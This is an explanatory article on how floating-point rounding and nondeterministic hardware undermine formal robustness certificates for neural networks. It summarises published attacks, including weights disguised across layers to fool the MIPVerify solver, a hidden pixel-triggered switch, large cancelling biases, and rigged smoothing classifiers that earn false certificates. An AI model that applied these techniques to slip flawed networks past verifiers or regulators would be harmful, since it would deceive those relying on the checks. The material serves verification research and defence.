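# How hardware noise and nondeterminism weaken software-level guarantees about neural networks

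## What a proof about a neural network covers, and what actually runs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some region. Such a proof normally concerns the ideal network, a function from real numbers to real numbers computed without error. A car or data centre runs the deployed network, a program with stored weights on a chip that rounds almost every result, adds numbers in whatever order is fastest and relies on memory that occasionally fails. The two networks' outputs are usually very close, but they are different functions, so a property proved for the ideal network can fail to hold for the deployed one. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this mismatch the implementation gap and observe that most publications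 in the field assume that a guarantee about the ideal network also holds for the deployed one.

### Robustness, soundness and completeness

A feed-forward classifier passes its input, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers and outputs one score for each class. A layer multiplies the incoming vector z by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a non-linear function to every entry. A common choice for this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer generally has no ReLU. The class with the highest score is the network's answer, and its margin over a competing class is the difference between the two scores.

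Networks trained only for accuracy often change their answer when the input changes very slightly. The robustness question is whether, for every x within a small distance ε of a fixed input x\*, the margin of x\*'s class over each other class stays positive. The meaning of "within ε" depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm every pixel may move by up to ε independently, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean distance. Other properties also require that a condition on the inputs imply a condition on the outputs. For example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

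Testing cannot settle such questions. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten digit and ε = 0.1. A strong attack, with 200 search steps from each of 10 random starting points, failed to change the network's answer from "eight", but an exhaustive search found an image in the same region that the network labelled "two".

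A verifier takes the network, x\* and ε, and returns true (a certificate), false or unknown. It is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns unknown is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that any search for misclassified inputs becomes a complete verifier if it returns true whenever it finds none, because no search can find an input that doesn't exist. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can pass a bad network, whereas an incomplete one may reject a good network.

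Incompleteness usually comes from a deliberate approximation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, explain that incomplete verifiers check a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce from the input region. If the whole set is safe, the certificate is sound. If part of it is unsafe, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those unsafe outputs. Complete verifiers use the exact set, which takes longer, so under a time limit they also leave some cases undecided.

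### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest of these shortcuts is interval bound propagation, and a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show it. Let the hidden neurons be

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and let h₁ be the score of class A and h₂ the score of class B. At x\* = (0.5, 0.3) the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so A wins with a margin of 0.6.

Now let each input move by up to ε = 0.05. The method describes each quantity by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b maps the centre to Wμ + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. Here the centres before the ReLU are 0.8 and 0.2, and both radii are 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which gives the intervals [0.7, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.3]. Because the ReLU never decreases, the method only has to apply it to the two ends of each interval, and these stay the same because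 they are all positive. The margin is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the verifier issues a certificate.

With ε = 0.2 the radii grow to 0.4. The intervals are then [0.4, 1.2] and [−0.2, 0.6], and the ReLU trims the second to [0, 0.6]. The lower bound on the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the verifier must return "unknown". But the network is robust here, since its smallest margin over the whole square is 0.2. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both. The smallest h₁ occurs at x₁ = 0.3 and the largest h₂ at x₁ = 0.7.

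The method is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues used this speed to train networks whose interval bounds are tight. More precise methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly pass linear expressions in the inputs from layer to layer instead of intervals, so some of the shared dependence on x₁ cancels.

### Solvers, branch and bound, and the Lipschitz check

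Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. A verifier combines the network's equations, the input region and the negation of the desired property into one formula. If it has no solution, the property holds. ReLUs make this difficult because each has two states, so a solver that tries every combination for n ReLUs may have to solve up to 2ⁿ linear subproblems. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Their Reluplex algorithm lets the ReLU equations be temporarily false while it searches for a solution, repairs them as it goes, and only occasionally splits a neuron into its two cases. It handled networks with 300 ReLUs each. The formulas it decides are explicitly in real arithmetic.

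Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) treats the same task as a search over linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Suppose that the input t of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. Tjeng and colleagues encode y = max(0, t) with one binary variable a:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = t when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A neuron whose interval does not cross zero, like the first neuron in the example above, needs no binary variable. Leaving out these variables helped the method handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, it found a misclassified neighbour for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest.

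Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splits. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, and if the bound is inconclusive, it divides the problem and tries again on each part. A typical split, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes, separates the inputs that make one chosen ReLU active from those that make it inactive. In the example with ε = 0.2, the second neuron is active where x₁ ≥ x₂, and the margin there is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Where x₁ < x₂, the neuron is inactive and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. Both cases are safe, so the verifier can certify the example, which it could not do with plain intervals alone. Branching makes bound propagation complete, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural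 Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verification methods are special cases of branch and bound. The approach still leads the field. α,β-CROWN, which runs bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs), won the field's annual competition in 2026, where the largest benchmark network had 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

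Lipschitz certification avoids the search altogether. It needs a number L such that the margin never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Then x\* is robust if

margin at x\* > L · ε

for every competing class. One way to get L is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers, the spectral norm being the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In the example the hidden layer contributes √2 and the final subtraction another √2, so L = 2, and the check certifies every Euclidean distance below 0.3. The check takes milliseconds per input, and recent work has applied it to models with billions of parameters, according to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The price is that one global L overstates the sensitivity of most networks at most inputs.

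All of these methods produce a positive lower bound on the margin, though sometimes it is barely above zero. Whether the margin stays positive on a chip depends on how the chip does arithmetic.

### Floating-point arithmetic

A floating-point number is written in base-2 scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a significand that holds the digits. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The formats that matter most for neural networks each use one bit for the sign and divide the rest as follows.

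| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Unit roundoff u | u in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 11 | 52 | 2⁻⁵³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| FP32 (single precision) | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP16 (half precision) | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that FP32 is the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries, while specialised chips tend to use shorter types. BF16, one such type, keeps the range of FP32 but loses most of its digits of precision.

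The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one correctly rounded operation can make. Write fl(a op b) for the result the machine returns, where op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The standard error model is then

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u,

as long as the result neither overflows the format nor falls below its normal range. The error d depends on a and b, and it is not random: the same operation on the same numbers in the same rounding mode always gives the same result.

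A neuron adds up many products, and the errors accumulate. For n products, the total error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, and this factor is roughly n·u when n·u is small. Murray notes that the bound holds for every order of addition. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, n·u is about 0.00024 in FP32. In FP16 it is 2, which makes the bound useless, although the actual error can be far smaller.

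The phrase "sum of the absolute values" matters when large terms cancel. In FP32, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Above 2²⁴ the representable numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 falls exactly between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it to 2²⁴. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Every operation stays within the error model, since the single rounding has a relative error just under 2⁻²⁴, but the answer 0 is wrong by 100%. In FP64 both orders give 1, and the same problem occurs when 2⁵³ replaces 2²⁴, an example given by Szász and colleagues.

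Rounding can also break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use as an activation, never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues give an FP32 example in which the computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger input pushes the denominator just past 16, where the gaps between representable numbers double. The denominator rounds up, so it grows by a third more than the numerator does, and the quotient falls. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be valid for the ideal network but not for the program.

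### From the ideal network to the chip

Rounding is harder to handle because the program is not fixed. Several layers of software and hardware stand between the formula and the result, and each can change some details of the computation.

Storing the weights is the first step, and it can change them. A weight of 0.1, for example, has no exact binary form, so the computer stores a rounded value. Switching to a shorter format changes every weight that the format cannot represent exactly. Verifiers mostly read networks in an exchange format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified, and there is no translation from the ONNX file back to the original implementation. The verified file and the shipped program may thus have been produced separately from the same trained network.

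The framework's graph, which lists the operations to perform, comes next. A runtime may rewrite this graph for speed, for example by fusing a convolution with the normalisation step after it. The rewritten graph is equal to the original in real arithmetic but rounds in different places. ONNX is little help in deciding which version is correct, because it does not specify the order of additions. Cordeiro and colleagues also found that its documentation described the convolution operator in a single sentence with no formula.

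Each operation then needs a kernel, a low-level routine for the particular chip. A convolution can run as an explicit loop, as a matrix multiplication, or through the Winograd or fast Fourier transform algorithms, and these add different numbers in different orders. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes auto-tuning, in which the framework runs small speed tests just before inference and uses the fastest algorithm, so the choice and the order of additions can change from one run to the next. Functions such as the exponential come from mathematical libraries whose results are often not correctly rounded, so the simple error model above does not cover them.

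The arithmetic units below the kernels determine how many additions happen in parallel and how precisely the chip holds a running total. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) summed the same 10,000 equal products in single precision on two Nvidia GPUs. The exact sum is 1, but the A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905.

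Finally, memory holds the weights and intermediate results, and a bit flip there can replace a stored weight with a very different number. No value of u covers this error, because it doesn't come from rounding.

In a large model, the combined effect can be visible. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, and changed only the serving software and the GPU. The probability of "Yes" was 0.38 on one system, 0.50 on another and 0.56 on a third. Small errors show up in cases like this, where the model gives both answers nearly equal probability. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless while the margin is large and becomes visible when it changes the leading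 class. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in software that serves language models, and attributes about 19% of them to floating-point instability with no logical mistake in the code. Most of the rest were ordinary bugs in the framework, the model code or the kernels, which a proof about the ideal network does not cover either.

### Two senses of soundness

Szász and colleagues turn this into a definition by making the environment an argument of the function. Let f(x; θ) be the ideal network with parameters θ, arranged so that its outputs are the margins over the competing classes. Let D be the set of all inputs within ε of x\*. A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it returns true,

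for all x in D: f(x; θ) ≥ 0.

Now let E be the deployment environment: the number format, the hardware, the software optimisations, the order of operations and any randomness in these. Let X be the set of inputs that the format can represent, and let r(x; θ, E) be the set of all outputs that the deployed network has a non-zero chance of producing on x. If the environment is deterministic, this set has one member. A verifier is practically sound for E if, whenever it returns true,

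for all x in D that belong to X, and for all z in r(x; θ, E): z ≥ 0.

Both conditions count a tie as a success. The second statement covers fewer inputs because X is finite, but it concerns a different function, so neither statement implies the other. For example, an ideal margin slightly below zero can round up to exactly zero, and the network then fails the first condition but passes the second.

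The more dangerous case is a certificate for a property that the deployed network violates, and the earlier sum is enough to produce one. Suppose a margin equals s − 0.5, where s is the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, so the ideal margin is 0.5. A careful verifier computes in FP32 with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If it adds in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, every step is exact, so it finds that s lies in [1, 1] and issues a certificate. The certificate is true of the ideal network, but a deployed network that adds in the order 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gets s = 0 and a margin of −0.5. If the verifier had used the deployed order, its first step would have given the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and its second would have put s in [0, 2], so it would have returned "unknown".

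Szász and colleagues prove in general that interval propagation covers the deployed result if it follows the order, precision and rounding of a deterministic environment. They also prove that if the environment allows any order of addition, there are always inputs and an order of addition for the verifier such that its interval misses a possible output. Giving the verifier more precision does not help, because even exact arithmetic would describe the ideal network, not the deployed one. The Lipschitz check has a related problem. Murray observes that a network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

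The field's standards have begun to record which of the two statements a tool is proving. VNN-LIB is the common language for verification queries, and its first version gave users no way to specify a number type. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lets users specify the floating-point type of each input and output. It also adds a type called real. Users who choose real allow the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accept that the result may be unsound for the network as executed.

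The competition has also had to choose an environment for checking counterexamples. When a tool claims to have found one, the organisers run that input through one fixed version of a standard runtime on a CPU. The counterexample can overturn another tool's certificate only if it succeeds there with no tolerance. Earlier rounds allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed runtime also computes in finite precision, and that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one runtime and invalid in another.

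## Rounding error and false certificates

A certificate is false if the deployed network gives a different answer somewhere within the certified distance ε. Rounding can cause this when the deployed network computes its scores or when the verifier computes its bounds, since most verifiers also round. Either error is enough on its own, so even a verifier that computes its bounds exactly can issue a false certificate.

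How much rounding it takes depends on how comfortably the input passed the check. Murray works this out for the Lipschitz check. Suppose x is a certified input and x′ is an input within ε that the deployed network classifies differently. Then

rounding error at x + rounding error at x′ ≥ slack + conservatism.

Both are errors in the margin. The slack is the margin at x minus L·ε, which is the amount by which x passed the check. The conservatism is how much L·ε overstates the true drop in the margin from x to x′.

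The two-neuron network from the previous section had a margin of 0.6 and L = 2. At a Euclidean distance of ε = 0.2, the slack is 0.2, about a million times larger than the rounding errors in FP32 for numbers of this size. At ε = 0.29999999, the slack is only 0.00000002, and rounding could decide the answer. Someone who controls only the inputs therefore has to find a case where the slack is almost zero, while someone who also controls the weights can make the rounding errors large.

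### Inputs at the edge of a certificate

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020, published in 2021), Jia and Rinard began with the harder case of a fixed, honestly trained network. They targeted MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which is complete and therefore has no deliberate conservatism to absorb rounding errors. They trained two small convolutional networks, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In the ℓ∞ norm, 94.63% of the MNIST test images were provably robust at ε = 0.1, and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255.

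The search has three steps:

1. Take a certified test image and dim it by multiplying every pixel by a number α. Adjust α until the verifier certifies the image but refuses one that is darker by less than 10⁻⁷ in α.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the certified region where the margin is smallest, to within 10⁻⁷. The ideal margin there is barely positive.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that point, keeping each change that lowers the deployed margin, for up to 1,000 rounds.

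Jia and Rinard prove that inputs this close to the edge of a certificate exist if the network is continuous, is robust at some input and does not give every input the same label, but the proof does not guarantee that dimming a particular image will reach one. The third step works because the output fluctuates erratically at this scale. The fluctuation appeared even when no ReLU changed state, so rounding was the only possible cause.

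Tests of 32 images from each dataset on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch produced counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Convolution routine | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd routine is fast but has the largest numerical error, and it produced the most counterexamples. In most of the failures, the search never got close enough to the boundary, either because the solver ran out of time or because its arithmetic differed too much from the routine's. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the second step brought the deployed margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of those, the margin was already negative before the third step began.

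These images are unusual, though, because Jia and Rinard dimmed each one specifically to put it on the edge of certification. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed versions. It was too conservative to certify images in the region where this attack works.

That protection disappears once the attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two scores. One is the constant 10⁻⁷, and the other is the output of a neuron that is always 0 in the region under exact arithmetic. The constant should therefore always be the higher score, and CROWN certified that it is. But to save time, CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active into one, which rounds differently from the layer-by-layer program. For all five routines, the search found an input on which the neuron's computed output exceeded 10⁻⁷. Multiplying both scores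 by 10⁷ and clipping them to between −2 and 2 makes them look ordinary, and splitting the large factor across several layers with smaller factors can hide it.

This is also a problem for the obvious fix of verifying at ε = 0.1 and guaranteeing only 0.09999. The margin must be larger than the rounding error, and the verifier provides no estimate of that error.

### Weights that make the solver round

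Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked MIPVerify through its own arithmetic. They used the cancelling sum from the previous section, in its FP64 form. Their network takes one number x between 0 and 1, and its central neuron computes

max(0, ω·B(x) − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge weight and B(x) equals 1 for x up to 0.5 and less than 1 above that. In the lower half of the range the exact result is 1, which puts x in the first class. In nearly all of the upper half the sum is far below zero, so the neuron outputs 0 and x belongs to the second class.

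The deployed program adds the 1 last, so it computes the sum correctly. The solver inside MIPVerify may add the terms in a different order, which users cannot easily control. When ω exceeds 2⁵³, ω + 1 − ω can round to 0, and the first class is then missing from the network as the solver computes it. The resulting certificate is false for both the ideal and the deployed network, so it fails both definitions of soundness.

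Zombori and colleagues tested values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. For each value, they tried 500 random settings of how steeply B falls, using the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. In every case, MIPVerify reported that the whole input range belonged to one class.

Anyone who inspects the weights would notice a value of 2⁵⁴. The paper therefore spreads ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of smaller weights. With 50 layers, these weights average only about 2.1. At ω = 2⁵⁴, between 92% and 99% of the disguised networks still defeated all three solvers, depending on the settings, and at larger ω every disguised network did.

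They then used the trick as a switch inside an MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had found misclassified neighbours for 4.38% of the test images at ε = 0.1. The switch turns on when the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, and it moves every answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing never triggers the switch. But a change well within ε = 0.1 can brighten the pixel enough to trigger it, so every test image now has a misclassified neighbour. MIPVerify again returned 4.38%, although the correct figure was now 100%.

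Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against this particular design. They changed each weight at random by up to one part in 10⁹, which left the accuracy at 98.11%. The two huge weights then no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is far larger than 1 in magnitude. About half the time it is negative, and the switch stays off permanently. In a case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify exposed it for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would survive this defence.

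### Certified distances that round up

Some verifiers return the largest distance they can certify, which they have to compute, and the result may round upwards. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the exact distance from x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for misclassified inputs in the small gap between the true R and a computed R that is too large. They moved from x straight towards the boundary, stopped at the computed R, and tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. One certified MNIST digit had a computed R of 333.6087764918925, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. They found a misclassified version at a slightly smaller computed distance, 333.6087764918924.

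Unlike Jia and Rinard, Jin and colleagues attacked unaltered test images. They trained 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits, and broke certificates for 44 of them, on up to 23.24% of the images. However, these figures rely on a distance that the attacker also computed in floating point, which may have been rounded down. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance instead, the attack worked on only 11 of the 45 classifiers and on at most 0.16% of the images. Much of the 23.24% rate is therefore due to how the distance was measured, though even the stricter rate would have been zero if the certificates were sound.

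Each neural network test began by finding a misclassified image and measuring its distance from the original image. A verifier then tried to certify the network for exactly that distance. Certification should always fail, because the region being checked includes the misclassified image. But a mixed-integer verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons, and 5,108 of 8,406 when training had forced the hidden weights to be positive. β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078 for a network with a single hidden neuron. The tests used only the computed distance, so every counterexample lies at the very edge of the region.

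Subtracting a small constant from R does not work in general, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues could still attack R − 0.1 for a specially built linear classifier, and with extreme weights and inputs the error in R reached about 1,000. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which returns a lower bound on R, reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

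Rounding can also make the computed Lipschitz constant too small. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) tested an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues on a network with two tiny weights of opposite sign. The network's classification changes at x = 0, so inputs near 0 are not robust. The earlier certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 instead of the safe bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹². With L = 0, any positive margin passes the check at every ε.

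### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a different kind of certification, popular because it places no conditions on the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p > ½, then no change to the input smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the Euclidean norm can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice p is a statistical lower bound estimated from perhaps 100,000 samples, so the certificate carries a small failure probability, typically 0.001.

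The theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping heavily. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, show that rounding can destroy this overlap. Their smallest example is a classifier that returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds, so the classifier is constant and any certificate for it is true. In floating point the equation tests, roughly, whether x could be the rounded result of adding some number to a. It held for every noisy copy of a in their run, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore returns 1 at a and 0 at 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a distance of 1.26 around a, although the input 0 is only 0.82 away.

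The effect is stronger for images, because each additional pixel makes it easier to tell two sets of noisy copies apart. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that the standard procedure certified at distance 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images, even though each of those images had a misclassified neighbour within distance 1.

Voráček and Hein's repair rounds the noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel values and draws those values directly from a table of probabilities computed to high precision, so no rounded addition takes place. If all images share the same noise, this increases the time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. They found no sign of the flaw in networks that were not built to exploit it. On these networks, the old and new procedures certify nearly the same share of images. At σ = 0.5 and distance 0.5, for example, both certified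 50.2%.

Jin and colleagues had reported otherwise, with success rates of up to 21.11% against smoothing on MNIST. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect sampling error. The attack evaluates many candidates by majority vote over a finite sample, so some will seem to change the answer by chance. The published rates fit that explanation, since the rate fell from 21.11% with 100 samples per vote to 4.79% with 10,000 in the same setting.

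### Counterexamples to a certifier that computes exactly

The certifier by Tobler and colleagues works in exact rational arithmetic, which removes one of the two sources of error, the rounding in the certifier's own calculations. It has a formal correctness proof, but the proof assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic. Murray asked whether the Lipschitz check is conservative enough to cover the rounding in the network's execution, using the three FP32 models on which the certifier was first evaluated. The models classify MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

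The first search allowed any FP32 input. Starting from a test image, it used a standard attack to cross the decision boundary, then repeatedly halved the line back towards the image until it had a certified point and a differently classified point within the certified distance. Murray collected 30 such pairs for each model and rechecked every one in exact arithmetic. The conservatism is therefore not enough in principle to prevent false certificates. But the distances were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. One step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, about 2,000 times the largest distance, so no two different 8-bit images can be that close. The distances depend on the number format. In FP64 they were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, while in FP16 they reached 9 × 10⁻³, which is more than two brightness steps.

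To test what matters to a user, the second search started from every certified test image and looked for another 8-bit image that was within the model's standard distance but classified differently. That distance is 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. The search found no such image.

Murray then added biases to the models, which originally had none. The altered MNIST model adds 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and the output layer subtracts exactly what this contributes to each output. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLUs are active. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on biases, so the certifier treats the altered model almost as it did the original.

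In FP32 the difference is large. Numbers between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, a range that includes one million, are 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625 apart. Anything less than half that amount, 0.03125, disappears when a program adds it to 1,000,000. Suppose that class A's score is the sum of two hidden signals of 0.03 each, and class B's score is a single signal of 0.04. In exact arithmetic A wins by 0.06 to 0.04. After the bias, the three neurons hold

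1,000,000.03 → 1,000,000
1,000,000.03 → 1,000,000
1,000,000.04 → 1,000,000.0625

The output layer subtracts 2,000,000 from A's total and 1,000,000 from B's. A is left with 0 and B with 0.0625, so B wins. In the real model, the output layer adds more error because it sums 128 products computed from numbers of this size and rounds along the way. Murray found that the bias increased the gap between the ideal and deployed outputs by a factor of about a million.

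Accuracy hardly reveals the change. The altered MNIST model classifies 98.33% of the test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and the other two lose less than two percentage points. The same search over 8-bit images at the standard distances now succeeded:

| Model | Added bias | FP32 spacing at that size | Refuted certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 0.0625 | 24 of 9,549 | 0.25% |
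| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 0.25 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, since the search can miss counterexamples that exist.

### Are the errors too small to matter?

For honestly trained FP32 networks, the evidence mostly supports the view that they are. Jia and Rinard had to dim their images very precisely, Voráček and Hein saw almost no change in ordinary models after their repair, and Murray found no counterexamples at standard distances. The inequality at the start of this section explains these results, since most test images pass with far more slack than the rounding error. Still, Murray tested three fairly small models, and failing to find counterexamples does not rule them out. That requires a proven bound on the rounding error, which Murray also develops.

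A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee small rounding errors. Voráček and Hein reasoned in 2022 that errors in networks with small Lipschitz constants will probably stay very small, because such networks do not magnify them. This holds for errors that one layer passes to the next, but each layer also adds new error. They put this new error at about 10⁻⁸ in FP32, but it grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. Murray's bias makes those numbers very large without changing the Lipschitz constant, so a certifier that uses only real arithmetic cannot distinguish the safe model from the altered one.

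The risk of a false certificate therefore depends heavily on who supplied the weights. Jia and Rinard consider a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier. Voráček and Hein imagine a manufacturer that has obtained a regulator's test images. It could use a rigged classifier close to those images and a normal network everywhere else, and so get excellent certificates for a product that behaves normally. In both cases, the person who benefits from a false certificate also chooses the weights, and can design them to cause an error that would almost never arise by accident.

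Verifiers can also give wrong results by accident. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally did so on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned invalid numbers for networks with pruned weights. Some verifiers account for rounding, but according to Murray's 2026 survey, most, including α,β-CROWN, still assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation.

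## Summation order, batching and outputs that change between runs

The false certificates above came from differences between an ideal network and one deployed program, but a server often doesn't run a program with a fixed order of operations. It can perform additions in a different order for each request, so the result may change even when the weights and input are the same.

A language model often produces different text from the same prompt, even when the software is set to make no random choices. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software normally picks the next token at random, favouring those with higher scores, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, which engineers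 call greedy decoding. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, and fixing the random seed does not prevent the variation.

### From a split sum to a different text

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the products. A GPU can compute a long sum on one core or divide it among several. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the products are 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027. Suppose the program rounds to BF16 after every addition. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so anything smaller than half of that disappears when added to 1.

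One core adding from left to right rounds away both small numbers and returns 1.0. With two cores, the first holds the 1.0 while the second computes 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, which is just large enough for the final addition to round up to 1.0078125. The way the GPU splits the sum determines the order of additions, which in turn determines the rounding. In FP32 both orders give the same answer for these three numbers.

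Differences like this arise in every layer and reach the logits. BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so any change to a logit in that range is at least that large. Such changes rarely matter, because the leading token is usually well ahead. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the top two tokens were close. One configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

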